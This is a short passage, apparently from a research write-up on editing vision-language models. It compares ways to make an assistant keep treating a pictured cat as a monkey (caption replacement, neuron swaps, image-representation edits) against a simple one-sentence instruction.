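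Someone may want every later answer to agree with the edited caption, so that the assistant keeps treating the animal as a monkey. Text replacement can't do this, and a neuron swap probably can't either. Edits to the image representation are better candidates, but the strongest ordinary alternative is an instruction such as "Treat the cat in this picture as a monkey". Since that takes only one sentence, an internal edit should have to work better to be worth using.
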